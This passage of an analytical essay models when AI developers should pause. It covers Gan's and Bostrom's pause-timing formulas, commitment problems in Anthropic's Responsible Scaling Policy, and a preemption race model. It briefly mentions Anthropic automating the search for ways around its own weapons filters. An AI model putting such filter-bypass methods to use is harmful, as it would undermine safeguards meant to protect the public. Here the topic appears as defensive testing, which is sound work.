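Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both things happen, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. In this scenario, a developer that pauses too early loses far less than one that saves its pause and never uses it. The AI Futures Project worries about the second mistake because a government may change its mind or recognise the right moment only after more dangerous models exist.

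AI might improve safety research by much more than a factor of three. If productivity rose tenfold, all early knowledge remained useful and the hazards without a pause stayed the same, the best time to start the pause under the formula would be around month six. The remaining risk would then be about 13.5%, compared with 15% for starting immediately.

Slower development strengthens the case for waiting. If the full-speed path takes 36 months and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 21, even when productivity stays constant. Waiting then lowers the remaining risk by only about one percentage point. If productivity also triples, the best time to start is month 26, and waiting lowers the remaining risk from 31% to 25%.

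"Early" in this model means the point at which AI fully automates coding. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median estimates for this between 2027 and 2030. The model doesn't compare a pause then with a pause today. In August the group agreed that AI development should slow sharply at that point but disagreed about whether it should slow immediately. Lifland wrote in December that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years.

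### Comparing the four options

Gan also compared the forecasters' options after adjusting each one to delay development by at most a year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe that remains under each option, starting from 75%, and lists two versions of the pause.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research half as productive | Productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 16% | 40% | 12% |
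| Pause, with compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | 10% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 81% | 56% |

The pause with safety research leaves 20% here instead of 15% because the developer puts half its compute back into capability research afterwards. Its compute has grown during the pause, so it advances faster than before and has less time to learn.

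The risk ceiling's results vary the most. Most of the delay it causes comes late, which keeps very capable models running for longer. If safety research is weak, the extra months add more danger than the research removes. If research becomes much more productive as models improve, the delay comes when it is most useful, and the ceiling is the best rule in the table. The forecasters' original preference for slowing down late therefore makes sense only if they are right about how much AI will help. Gan's developer slows just enough to stay under the ceiling, and a more careful plan might do better.

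Because compute keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. The developer restarts with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause without learning raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. The benefit of the early pause disappears if moving faster makes each step more dangerous. Many critics of pauses fear this, because a large stock of unused compute, or "compute overhang", could lead to a sudden jump once the pause ends.

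### Two promises that may conflict

Gan shows that a regulator may be unable to guarantee both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. The developer needs about 4.05 units of knowledge, the natural logarithm of 57, to bring the hazard under the ceiling. It can gain 0.236 units a month by putting all its compute into safety research, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, including 12 months of permitted delay after the 18 months of normal development.

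The required time is inversely proportional to research productivity. At half the fitted productivity, it would be 34 months, which is too long. A regulator can't guarantee both promises under any rule unless it can rule out productivity below about 57% of the fitted value (17.2/30).

A productivity above 0.57 isn't enough to make the promises safe, because the calculation leaves no compute for development. Gan found a plan that works down to 0.69. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original path. Because its compute has quadrupled, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves a risk of 8%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a suitable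 plan exists.

Better evidence would let the developer keep both promises with a much smaller loss to customers. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4% of five years' value. Measuring how much safety research reduces the danger may therefore be one of the most valuable things to do before a pause.

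A ceiling on the monthly hazard also limits total risk less than it appears to. A hazard that stayed at this ceiling for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. The 12-month pause leaves a total risk of only 15%, but the hazard exceeds the ceiling near the end. A regulator that cares mainly about total risk should limit it directly.

### Paying for safety without a delay

A developer can do some extra safety research without using any of its months of pause by taking the compute from customers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares this with taking compute from capability research.

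Taking the compute from customers doesn't delay any stage of development. If it comes from capability research instead, each stage arrives later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build. But the developer also spends longer with each dangerous model, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research is finished.

Which source is cheaper depends on how much of that compute customers can eventually use. In the main scenario, customers are cheaper if they end up with more than 63.5% of all compute. Below that share, the developer should take some from capability research too. The starting shares also matter. Gan cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that starting split, cutting capability research is cheaper.

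Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Using it for safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without slowing capability research. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. Early safety research works well because its findings protect against more of the later hazard, and because customers lose less while models are still relatively weak.

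This calculation uses the same unmeasured estimate of research productivity as the pause model. It still suggests that a developer with few months to spare should move compute into safety research before pausing, since that leaves its whole pause available for later.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch AI far more capable than people. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause briefly before releasing it at full scale.

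Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and most disease, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

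The more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research lowers the danger. Let p be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces it. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

A result of zero or less means launching at once. With p at 50%, the formula gives these waits:

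| Yearly reduction in the danger | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if research progresses at an intermediate rate, because with almost no progress people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and with very fast progress a short wait is enough. After the 9.4-year wait, the launch would still have about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

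#### Phases of safety progress

In a more detailed version, Bostrom divides the wait into phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system is technically ready, and safety progress is moderate because researchers can study only weaker models. Phase 2 is the deliberate pause that follows, and it has four parts:

- **2a:** Very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, because researchers can finally examine the real system and use it to help with their work.
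- **2b:** Fast progress for about a year.
- **2c:** Moderate progress for several years, as the easier problems run out.
- **2d:** Very slow progress from then on.

The best pause in this version usually lasts a few months to a few years and covers the first two parts. Sometimes it is even worth speeding up Phase 1 to reach those parts sooner.

Other assumptions change the length of the best pause. People who are less willing to gamble with the years they already have should wait longer, and so should everyone if medicine improves without superintelligence. For example, if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait now. The best pause is shorter if the world is more dangerous, perhaps because weaker AI systems have spread the ability to make weapons. Old and sick people have reason to want an earlier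 launch than the young and healthy.

In Bostrom's model, the developer can also test the system repeatedly during Phase 2. A test fails with a probability equal to the system's current risk, so testing can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed launch date. The developer launches after enough passes and keeps working after failures, which makes the plan a real option.

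#### Why the two models disagree

Gan favours pausing before the most capable systems exist, and Bostrom favours pausing afterwards. They differ partly because Bostrom expects a burst of research progress once the final system is available, while Gan's main scenario has no such burst.

Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous it is to keep a finished system. In Bostrom's model, AI causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it. During the pause, people face ordinary mortality of about 0.2% a month, with at most a moderate increase from other dangers. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final model has a state hazard of 0.60 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in one month of pausing. A late pause makes sense only if the developer can contain the system during it. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove all the danger.

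Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A temporary ban might become permanent, or its enforcement might give a government too much power. He considers it less risky for a leading developer to pause and use up its own lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months long.

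### Whose lives count

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this paper alarming. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes three main objections.

The first is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which is odd for a philosopher whose earlier work gave them enormous weight. He openly acknowledges the omission in the paper, but Häggström calls this acknowledgement a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as merely the result of one set of assumptions, even though policymakers may act on it.

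The second objection is that the model measures well-being and mostly leaves out what people want. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. The third is that the paper does not address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf.

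Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from other readers. He says he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth, but it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He did the same in some earlier papers for a view that counts all possible future people. He adds that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. People's concern for their children favours a longer wait, but he points out that they also care about their parents, who would benefit from a shorter one.

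Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, but the result here depends heavily on which view is chosen. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If people now alive also value humanity's survival as much as their own chance of a 1,400-year life, the best wait rises to about 17 years and the risk at launch falls to about 8%. If they value it ten times as much, the best wait is about 39 years. The model is therefore a poor basis for hurrying if one cares about future generations. Bostrom's replies also leave the objection about consent unanswered, since nobody may have the right to take a gamble for other people, even one that is good for them on average.

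### Was 2023 too early?

Karnofsky believes that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one when the first company commitments implied a pause. He thinks a 2023 pause would have deprived researchers of many chances to learn about safety, and the world of many chances to learn about AI, while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. He also sees no realistic way campaigners could have achieved it.

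In terms of the formula for a month's value, Karnofsky is saying that a month in 2023 would have produced little knowledge. Pausing then carried very little hazard, and nearly all the danger was still to come, so even modest learning would have justified a pause if the supply of months had been unlimited. But it was limited, and researchers would have better models to study later.

One of his critics accepts much of this and doesn't think a short pause in 2023 would have been useful on its own. The critic would prefer to halt progress at roughly the level of capability expected in early 2027, but thinks an earlier pause was worth supporting because it would have made later ones much more likely. Governments can't arrange a worldwide halt at short notice, so a campaign that waits for the ideal moment will probably miss it.

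An early pause could also change the chance of a later one, which Gan's formula leaves out. In his main scenario, a well-timed pause lowers the risk by 60 percentage points. If an early pause made a well-timed later pause five points more likely, it would lower the overall risk by three points, even if nobody learned anything from it. But Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to accept another. If the early pause made the later one five points less likely, it would raise the overall risk by three points.

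Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could find out by first requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research. Officials would practice enforcing a limit, and the country would use up little of its lead.

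## Keeping a promise while staying free to learn

A laboratory that plans a precaution for next year may no longer want it when the time comes. It may have learned that the danger is smaller than it thought, in which case it should change the plan. But the freedom to change the plan also lets it drop a precaution it still needs, because the launch is close and payment is due. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, and people inside the laboratory may not be sure either.

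### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will predictably want to abandon it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the problem famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, where one of their examples is a flood plain on which it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it won't pay for flood defences there, but once the houses exist, paying for them is the better choice, so people who foresee this will build anyway.

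A promise to pause can fail in the same way. If investors and customers expect a company to release its next model whatever the tests show, they will make plans that depend on the release. Those plans make a pause more expensive, so the company is more likely to break its promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids this problem, but only because the regulator's goals in their model never change.

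### A developer that expects to change its mind

Suppose a trigger has a 20% chance of firing next year. If it fires and the company does nothing, the expected harm is 40. Keeping the promise prevents the harm but costs 18, because the company has to hold back its model while engineers build the safeguards. If the company spends 1 on readiness today, keeping the promise will cost only 10.

| Plan | Expected cost |
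|---|---|
| Prepare, then keep the promise | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 |
| Keep the promise without preparing | 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 |
| Break the promise without preparing | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| Prepare, then break the promise | 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9 |

Today the managers count all of the harm, so they prefer the first plan. But they expect that when a launch is days away, the company will count only a tenth of the harm, since most of it would fall on other people. It will then compare a cost of 10 with a harm of 4 and break the promise, even if it has prepared. Since preparing would then raise the expected cost from 8 to 9 without preventing any harm, the managers don't prepare. Their expected cost is 8, although a plan with an expected cost of 3 was available.

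Doubt about whether the promise will be kept can have this effect by itself. If the chance that it will be broken is q, preparing costs 1 and saves 0.2 × 8 × (1 − q) on average, so managers who think q is above 37.5% should not spend the money.

A company can sometimes protect itself by greatly reducing the cost of keeping its promise. Suppose that spending 3 on readiness would cut the later cost to 3.5. The total would be 3.7, so a company that trusted itself would spend only 1. But 3.5 is less than the 4 that the company would still count under pressure, so it would keep its promise after spending 3. A company that doubts its resolve may therefore need more readiness than one that doesn't.

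### What flexibility is worth

Binding promises can also raise expected cost, because the trigger may be mistaken. Suppose there is a 25% chance that, once the trigger fires, the company will discover that the danger was never there, and the average harm is still 40. If the company prepares and drops the promise only when the trigger is mistaken, its expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 = 2.5. If it has to keep the promise whatever it learns, its expected cost is 3.

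The freedom to revise is worth 0.5 if the company uses it honestly, but the expected cost rises to 9 if the company uses it to escape a promise it should keep. The freedom is therefore worth having only if the chance of misuse is below about 8%. That limit would be higher if triggers were less reliable or responses more expensive.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this trade-off through a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend, and who may also turn out to need the money in a way nobody else can verify. The best rule always sets a minimum amount of saving, and in many cases that is all it sets, so the person is free to save more. A developer following this rule would bind itself to a minimum set of protections and use its judgement about anything further. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's policy is about whether anyone can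 define such a minimum for models that don't exist yet.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each one would need. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

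Anthropic hoped the promise would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. The company knew the highest levels might require protections it couldn't provide alone, and expected governments to be helping by then.

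Anthropic says the first two hopes largely came true. Its staff built much better filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such policies. But the thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks, and governments moved slowly.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and helped write the latest major version of the policy, explains that a promise was useful inside the company because filters work only if many teams cooperate. Engineers have to build them into every product, someone has to decide which customers get exemptions, and partner companies that offer Claude have to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like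 the policy, though he isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort. He has an interest in the policy's reputation, but the company did have to build the filters.

The company has since revised the policy eight times. The table lists the main changes in the versions that altered what the company had to do.

| Version | Firmer | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research | Dropped the numerical buffer and doubled the time between tests |
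| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests by the time models reached the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Left more kinds of insider out of the security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Added regular risk reports and published goals | Dropped the promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave an oversight trust power over outside reviews | None |
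| 3.4, July 2026 | Required the company to disclose each redaction | Allowed it to show the full report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance |

Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified or redefined thresholds.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

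The recommendations for the industry are demanding. One is that a developer whose models could automate AI research should show that even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. In each report, it has to explain why the benefits justify the risks.

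An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
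- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their level of safety.
- **A competitor finds a better protection.** If Anthropic could adopt the protection at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

No delay is required in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case that most worries people. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to find. The first two conditions also apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic decides whether they have.

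Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, keeps these conditions and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This makes clear that Anthropic is free to pause in those cases but doesn't oblige it to.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic and Karnofsky make three main arguments. The first is that the thresholds were too ambiguous, since a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it.

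The second is that the promise created bad incentives. The higher levels would have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought that models might reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the protections in time without a pause, possibly for years, or a similarly severe slowdown. Because a finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have been so disruptive, staff would have been under constant pressure to argue that the model fell just short of it, or that weaker protections were enough. Karnofsky expects franker reports when a bad finding doesn't trigger a response the company considers unreasonable.

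Their third argument is that Anthropic could not make AI safe by pausing while others continued. Karnofsky thinks that a lone pause would have made the company look alarmist and helped its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He accepts that such a pause could be right in some future situation, but doubts that anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to make a promise about it. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, because an impossible goal distorts priorities.

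Karnofsky also defends the change as honest. He doesn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he sees little value in letting regulators think otherwise.

### The case against dropping it

Critics answer that a promise never bound anyone if its author could rewrite it. In their view, whether Anthropic would pause depended only on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, whatever the policy said, because they could change the text.

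People also relied on the promise. One critic reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Another says people made career decisions because of it. These critics expected the company to adjust its protections as it learned, but not to remove the central commitment.

Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to mistake the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

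The text supports him on the right to revise. But a company that opens its policy with a "public commitment" should expect people to rely on it, and those people are not at fault for giving less weight to the exception. The private assurances are harder to assess because outsiders have only the critics' recollections.

Anthropic argues that careful developers shouldn't fall behind careless ones. Another objection to this argument is that a developer is no longer being careful if it matches a careless competitor's pace and has the same gaps in its protections. And if no company promises to show that its models are safe before releasing them, releasing them without that evidence may become normal.

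GovAI weighs the risk that other companies will weaken their own policies against the benefit of Anthropic being honest about its constraints. It also points out that the new system relies heavily on Anthropic's reports about itself. I think the second point matters more for anyone judging the policy from outside.

The history looks much like the worked example. Anthropic kept its promise in May 2025, when it could install the ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost, and dropped it when keeping it might have meant stopping for years. The promise changed what the company built, so critics go too far when they say it never bound anyone. But the only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment, so it could last only while keeping it hurt the company less than the embarrassment would.

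### What Anthropic did next

The public record doesn't show Anthropic spending less on readiness after February 2026, as the worked example alone would imply. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October it completed a goal set for January 2027. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters, aiming to match everything that hundreds of outside participants had found in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting such flaws. Anthropic had originally expressed only moderate confidence that it could do this.

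That is an achievement, and it supports Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals. It is weaker evidence about the hardest protections, such as security against the most capable states. For those, the company commits in its roadmap to research projects rather than to a level of security.

Then, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic slowed down without having promised to. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

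The delay shows that a company can act cautiously without a rigid rule. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has made enough progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can easily reverse them.

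Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors will punish every delay. They might react very differently to a year-long pause.

### Devices that could make a promise hold

A company acting alone should probably combine a short list of minimum protections, an escape clause that requires a public admission, and a rule that makes the list harder to shorten than to extend. None of these has been used in AI long enough to show that it works.

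#### Escape clauses

An escape clause states a condition under which a promise no longer binds. When METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that a company could reserve the right to continue development if careless competitors were pressing ahead. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its development was no longer safe.

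The company gives up little flexibility this way, because it can still respond to the problem it foresaw. The admission discourages misuse. In the worked example, the company under pressure compares a cost of 10 with a harm it counts as 4. It keeps the promise if using the clause would bring more than 6 in lost trust and official attention.

Anthropic's experience is discouraging. Its earlier policy contained a clause of this kind, but the company rewrote the policy before it needed the clause. Karnofsky considered presenting the new policy as what Anthropic would do if it used the clause. He decided against it, though he doesn't think presenting it that way would obviously have been wrong.

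Anthropic's current policy keeps part of this idea. Anthropic might judge that AI is creating a high risk across the industry but go ahead, partly because others would create much of that risk anyway. It would then have to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report. Unlike METR's clause, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to notify the government.

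#### Notice periods

A company could promise to announce any weakening of its policy, say, 90 days before the change takes effect. This would prevent the company from rewriting a threshold in the week a model crosses it, and give employees, customers and regulators time to object. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

The drawback is that a mistaken rule stays in force for three more months. At the current pace, capabilities grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that time, so the delay would matter to a company. The company should be able to tighten the policy at once, since waiting to add a protection would defeat the purpose.

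American government agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. This requirement makes sudden changes difficult, and courts can enforce it. But a company that can rewrite its whole policy can also change the notice period, unless it puts the period in a contract or its corporate charter.

#### Outside assessors

A company keeps most of its flexibility if outside assessors only publish their opinion. There is some evidence that assessors will disagree with a company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

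The disagreement shows a weakness in the policy. An outside review is compulsory only when a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it can avoid a compulsory review by deciding that the model has not, and this is the judgement that most needs checking. It helps that the trust can now request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers.

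Assessors also depend on the company for evidence and for permission to publish it. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's companion study on the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it did so to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

The review was also slow. METR published it on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered, and capabilities double in about that time. Assessors this slow can hold a company to account for a past decision but can't trigger the next one. To do that, they would need to work inside the company and report before a launch.

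#### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

The saving model suggests making protections easier to add than to remove. The chief executive could add one immediately, but removing one would require a delay and the trust's consent. Anthropic currently uses the same procedure for both. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which has no veto.

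Such a rule makes protections that turn out to be too strict last longer. It can also discourage a company from adopting protections if managers know the protections will be hard to remove. The minimum should therefore contain only protections that the company is fairly sure it will want, such as filters for weapons questions.

Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. Most of Anthropic's larger revisions loosened some requirements and tightened others, and redefining a threshold can have effects that outsiders don't notice. A workable test is to apply the old and new versions to the company's existing models and its next planned one. If any of them would face fewer requirements under the new version, the slower procedure applies.

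Anthropic has not adopted this rule, so there is no direct evidence that it would hold. But the company gave the trust more power in April 2026, two months after dropping its main promise. This suggests that a board will sometimes accept limits on itself when they don't threaten a launch.

#### Financial penalties

A company could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it released a model without the promised protections. In the worked example, where the response costs 10, the deposit would have to be worth more than 6 to the company. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, so a useful deposit for a company of that size might have to be billions of dollars.

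American coal-mining companies post bonds that they get back after restoring the land. Inspectors can see whether a company has restored a hillside, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. An honest company could lose its bond if they judged this wrongly. Penalties therefore suit promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a report on time or running a test before release. No leading AI developer is known to have posted such a bond.

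#### Law

A law can hold a company to a promise it later wants to abandon. It also binds the company's domestic competitors, which removes much of Anthropic's reason for not acting alone. But law reduces flexibility more than other ways of committing do, because the company can't correct a bad law and the legislature may take years to do so.

Existing laws leave developers a good deal of freedom. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new one with its reasons within 30 days, so the law enforces only the current version. Anthropic also uses a separate document to meet such requirements, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily lead to a fine.

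One of Karnofsky's critics points out that the European code of practice goes further, because developers who sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each developer also helps to define what is acceptable, so a company could evade this promise too by revising the definition. To prevent that, a regulator would need the power to reject the definition.

Lawsuits are another penalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. It discourages harms that a company could afford to pay for, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company long before it had compensated the victims. For those harms, a legislature has to set minimum protections beforehand and give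 a regulator the power to stop a release.

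## Allowing for rivals

A laboratory that holds back a launch in order to learn more may find that a competitor has launched first. In an earlier example, an AI system would bring benefits of 20 but had a 30% chance of doing harm of 50. Launching it at once was worth 5 on average, and waiting for a perfect test was worth 14. Now suppose there is a chance q that a rival launches an equally dangerous system, untested, during the wait. The rival then takes all the benefits, and the laboratory suffers any harm along with everyone else. Waiting is worth

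14 × (1 − q) − 15 × q

This falls below 5 when q is above about 31%. If the harm fell only on whoever launched, the laboratory could accept a q of up to 64%. Shared harm makes waiting less attractive because the laboratory can no longer avoid the harm by waiting.

A rival also raises the expected cost of waiting to install a safeguard. In the act-now test, an emergency response cost 2, partly because the laboratory might have to hold back a product. If the delay would let a competitor take the market, the same response might cost 10. With a three-month response lag, the expected cost of waiting for a sign then rises from 0.68 to 1.03. Installing the safeguard now costs 1, so the laboratory should do that instead of waiting. Competition is therefore a reason to build safeguards early, though people often treat it as a reason to have fewer of them.

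### Preemption

Economists call it preemption when each side acts early because the other might. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. The first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. If one firm planned to adopt on the date that suited it best, the other could gain by adopting slightly earlier, and the first would then want to move earlier still. This continues until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

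Rivals don't always rush, however. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that can start research toward a patent only one of them can win. The patent's value changes at random, and the time a discovery takes is also random. With enough uncertainty, both firms hold back because neither wants to start a race, and they may even wait longer than a firm with no rival would. One reason they hold back is that a firm that starts second can still make the discovery first, so it loses less by letting the other begin.

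### Tan's race to deploy AGI

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies preemption to two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Let V be the value of AGI and I the cost of launching it. The system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, with probability π. If it isn't aligned, each state suffers harm of D, whichever of them launched it. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

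Launching first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better once V passes the preemption threshold:

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But a launch is worth more than nothing only when V passes the survival threshold:

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Suppose launching costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80%, the harm is 100 and second place is worth nothing. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If AGI is worth 30, the state that launches expects to lose 6, and the state that comes second expects to lose 20. Each would therefore rather launch, even at an expected loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

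If the harm doubles to 200, the survival threshold rises to 62.5 but the preemption threshold stays at 12.5. A greater shared danger therefore widens the gap between them without making either state more careful. Tan's formula for this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the result follows from the equations above. A planner who counted the harm to both states would launch only above 62.5 even if the harm were still 100.

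Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster well short of extinction, would not stop the race. It might convince both states that the harm would be greater than they had thought, but greater harm does not change the preemption threshold unless the states disagree about whose system is safer. If each believes its own is safer, greater harm lowers the threshold, so a warning shot could speed up the race. Suppose a state puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Its preemption threshold is 6.25 when the harm is 100 and zero when the harm is 200. At zero, the state would launch even if AGI had no value, to stop its rival from launching. Tan allows that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers deposit money that they would lose for an unsafe launch.

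#### If second place is worth something

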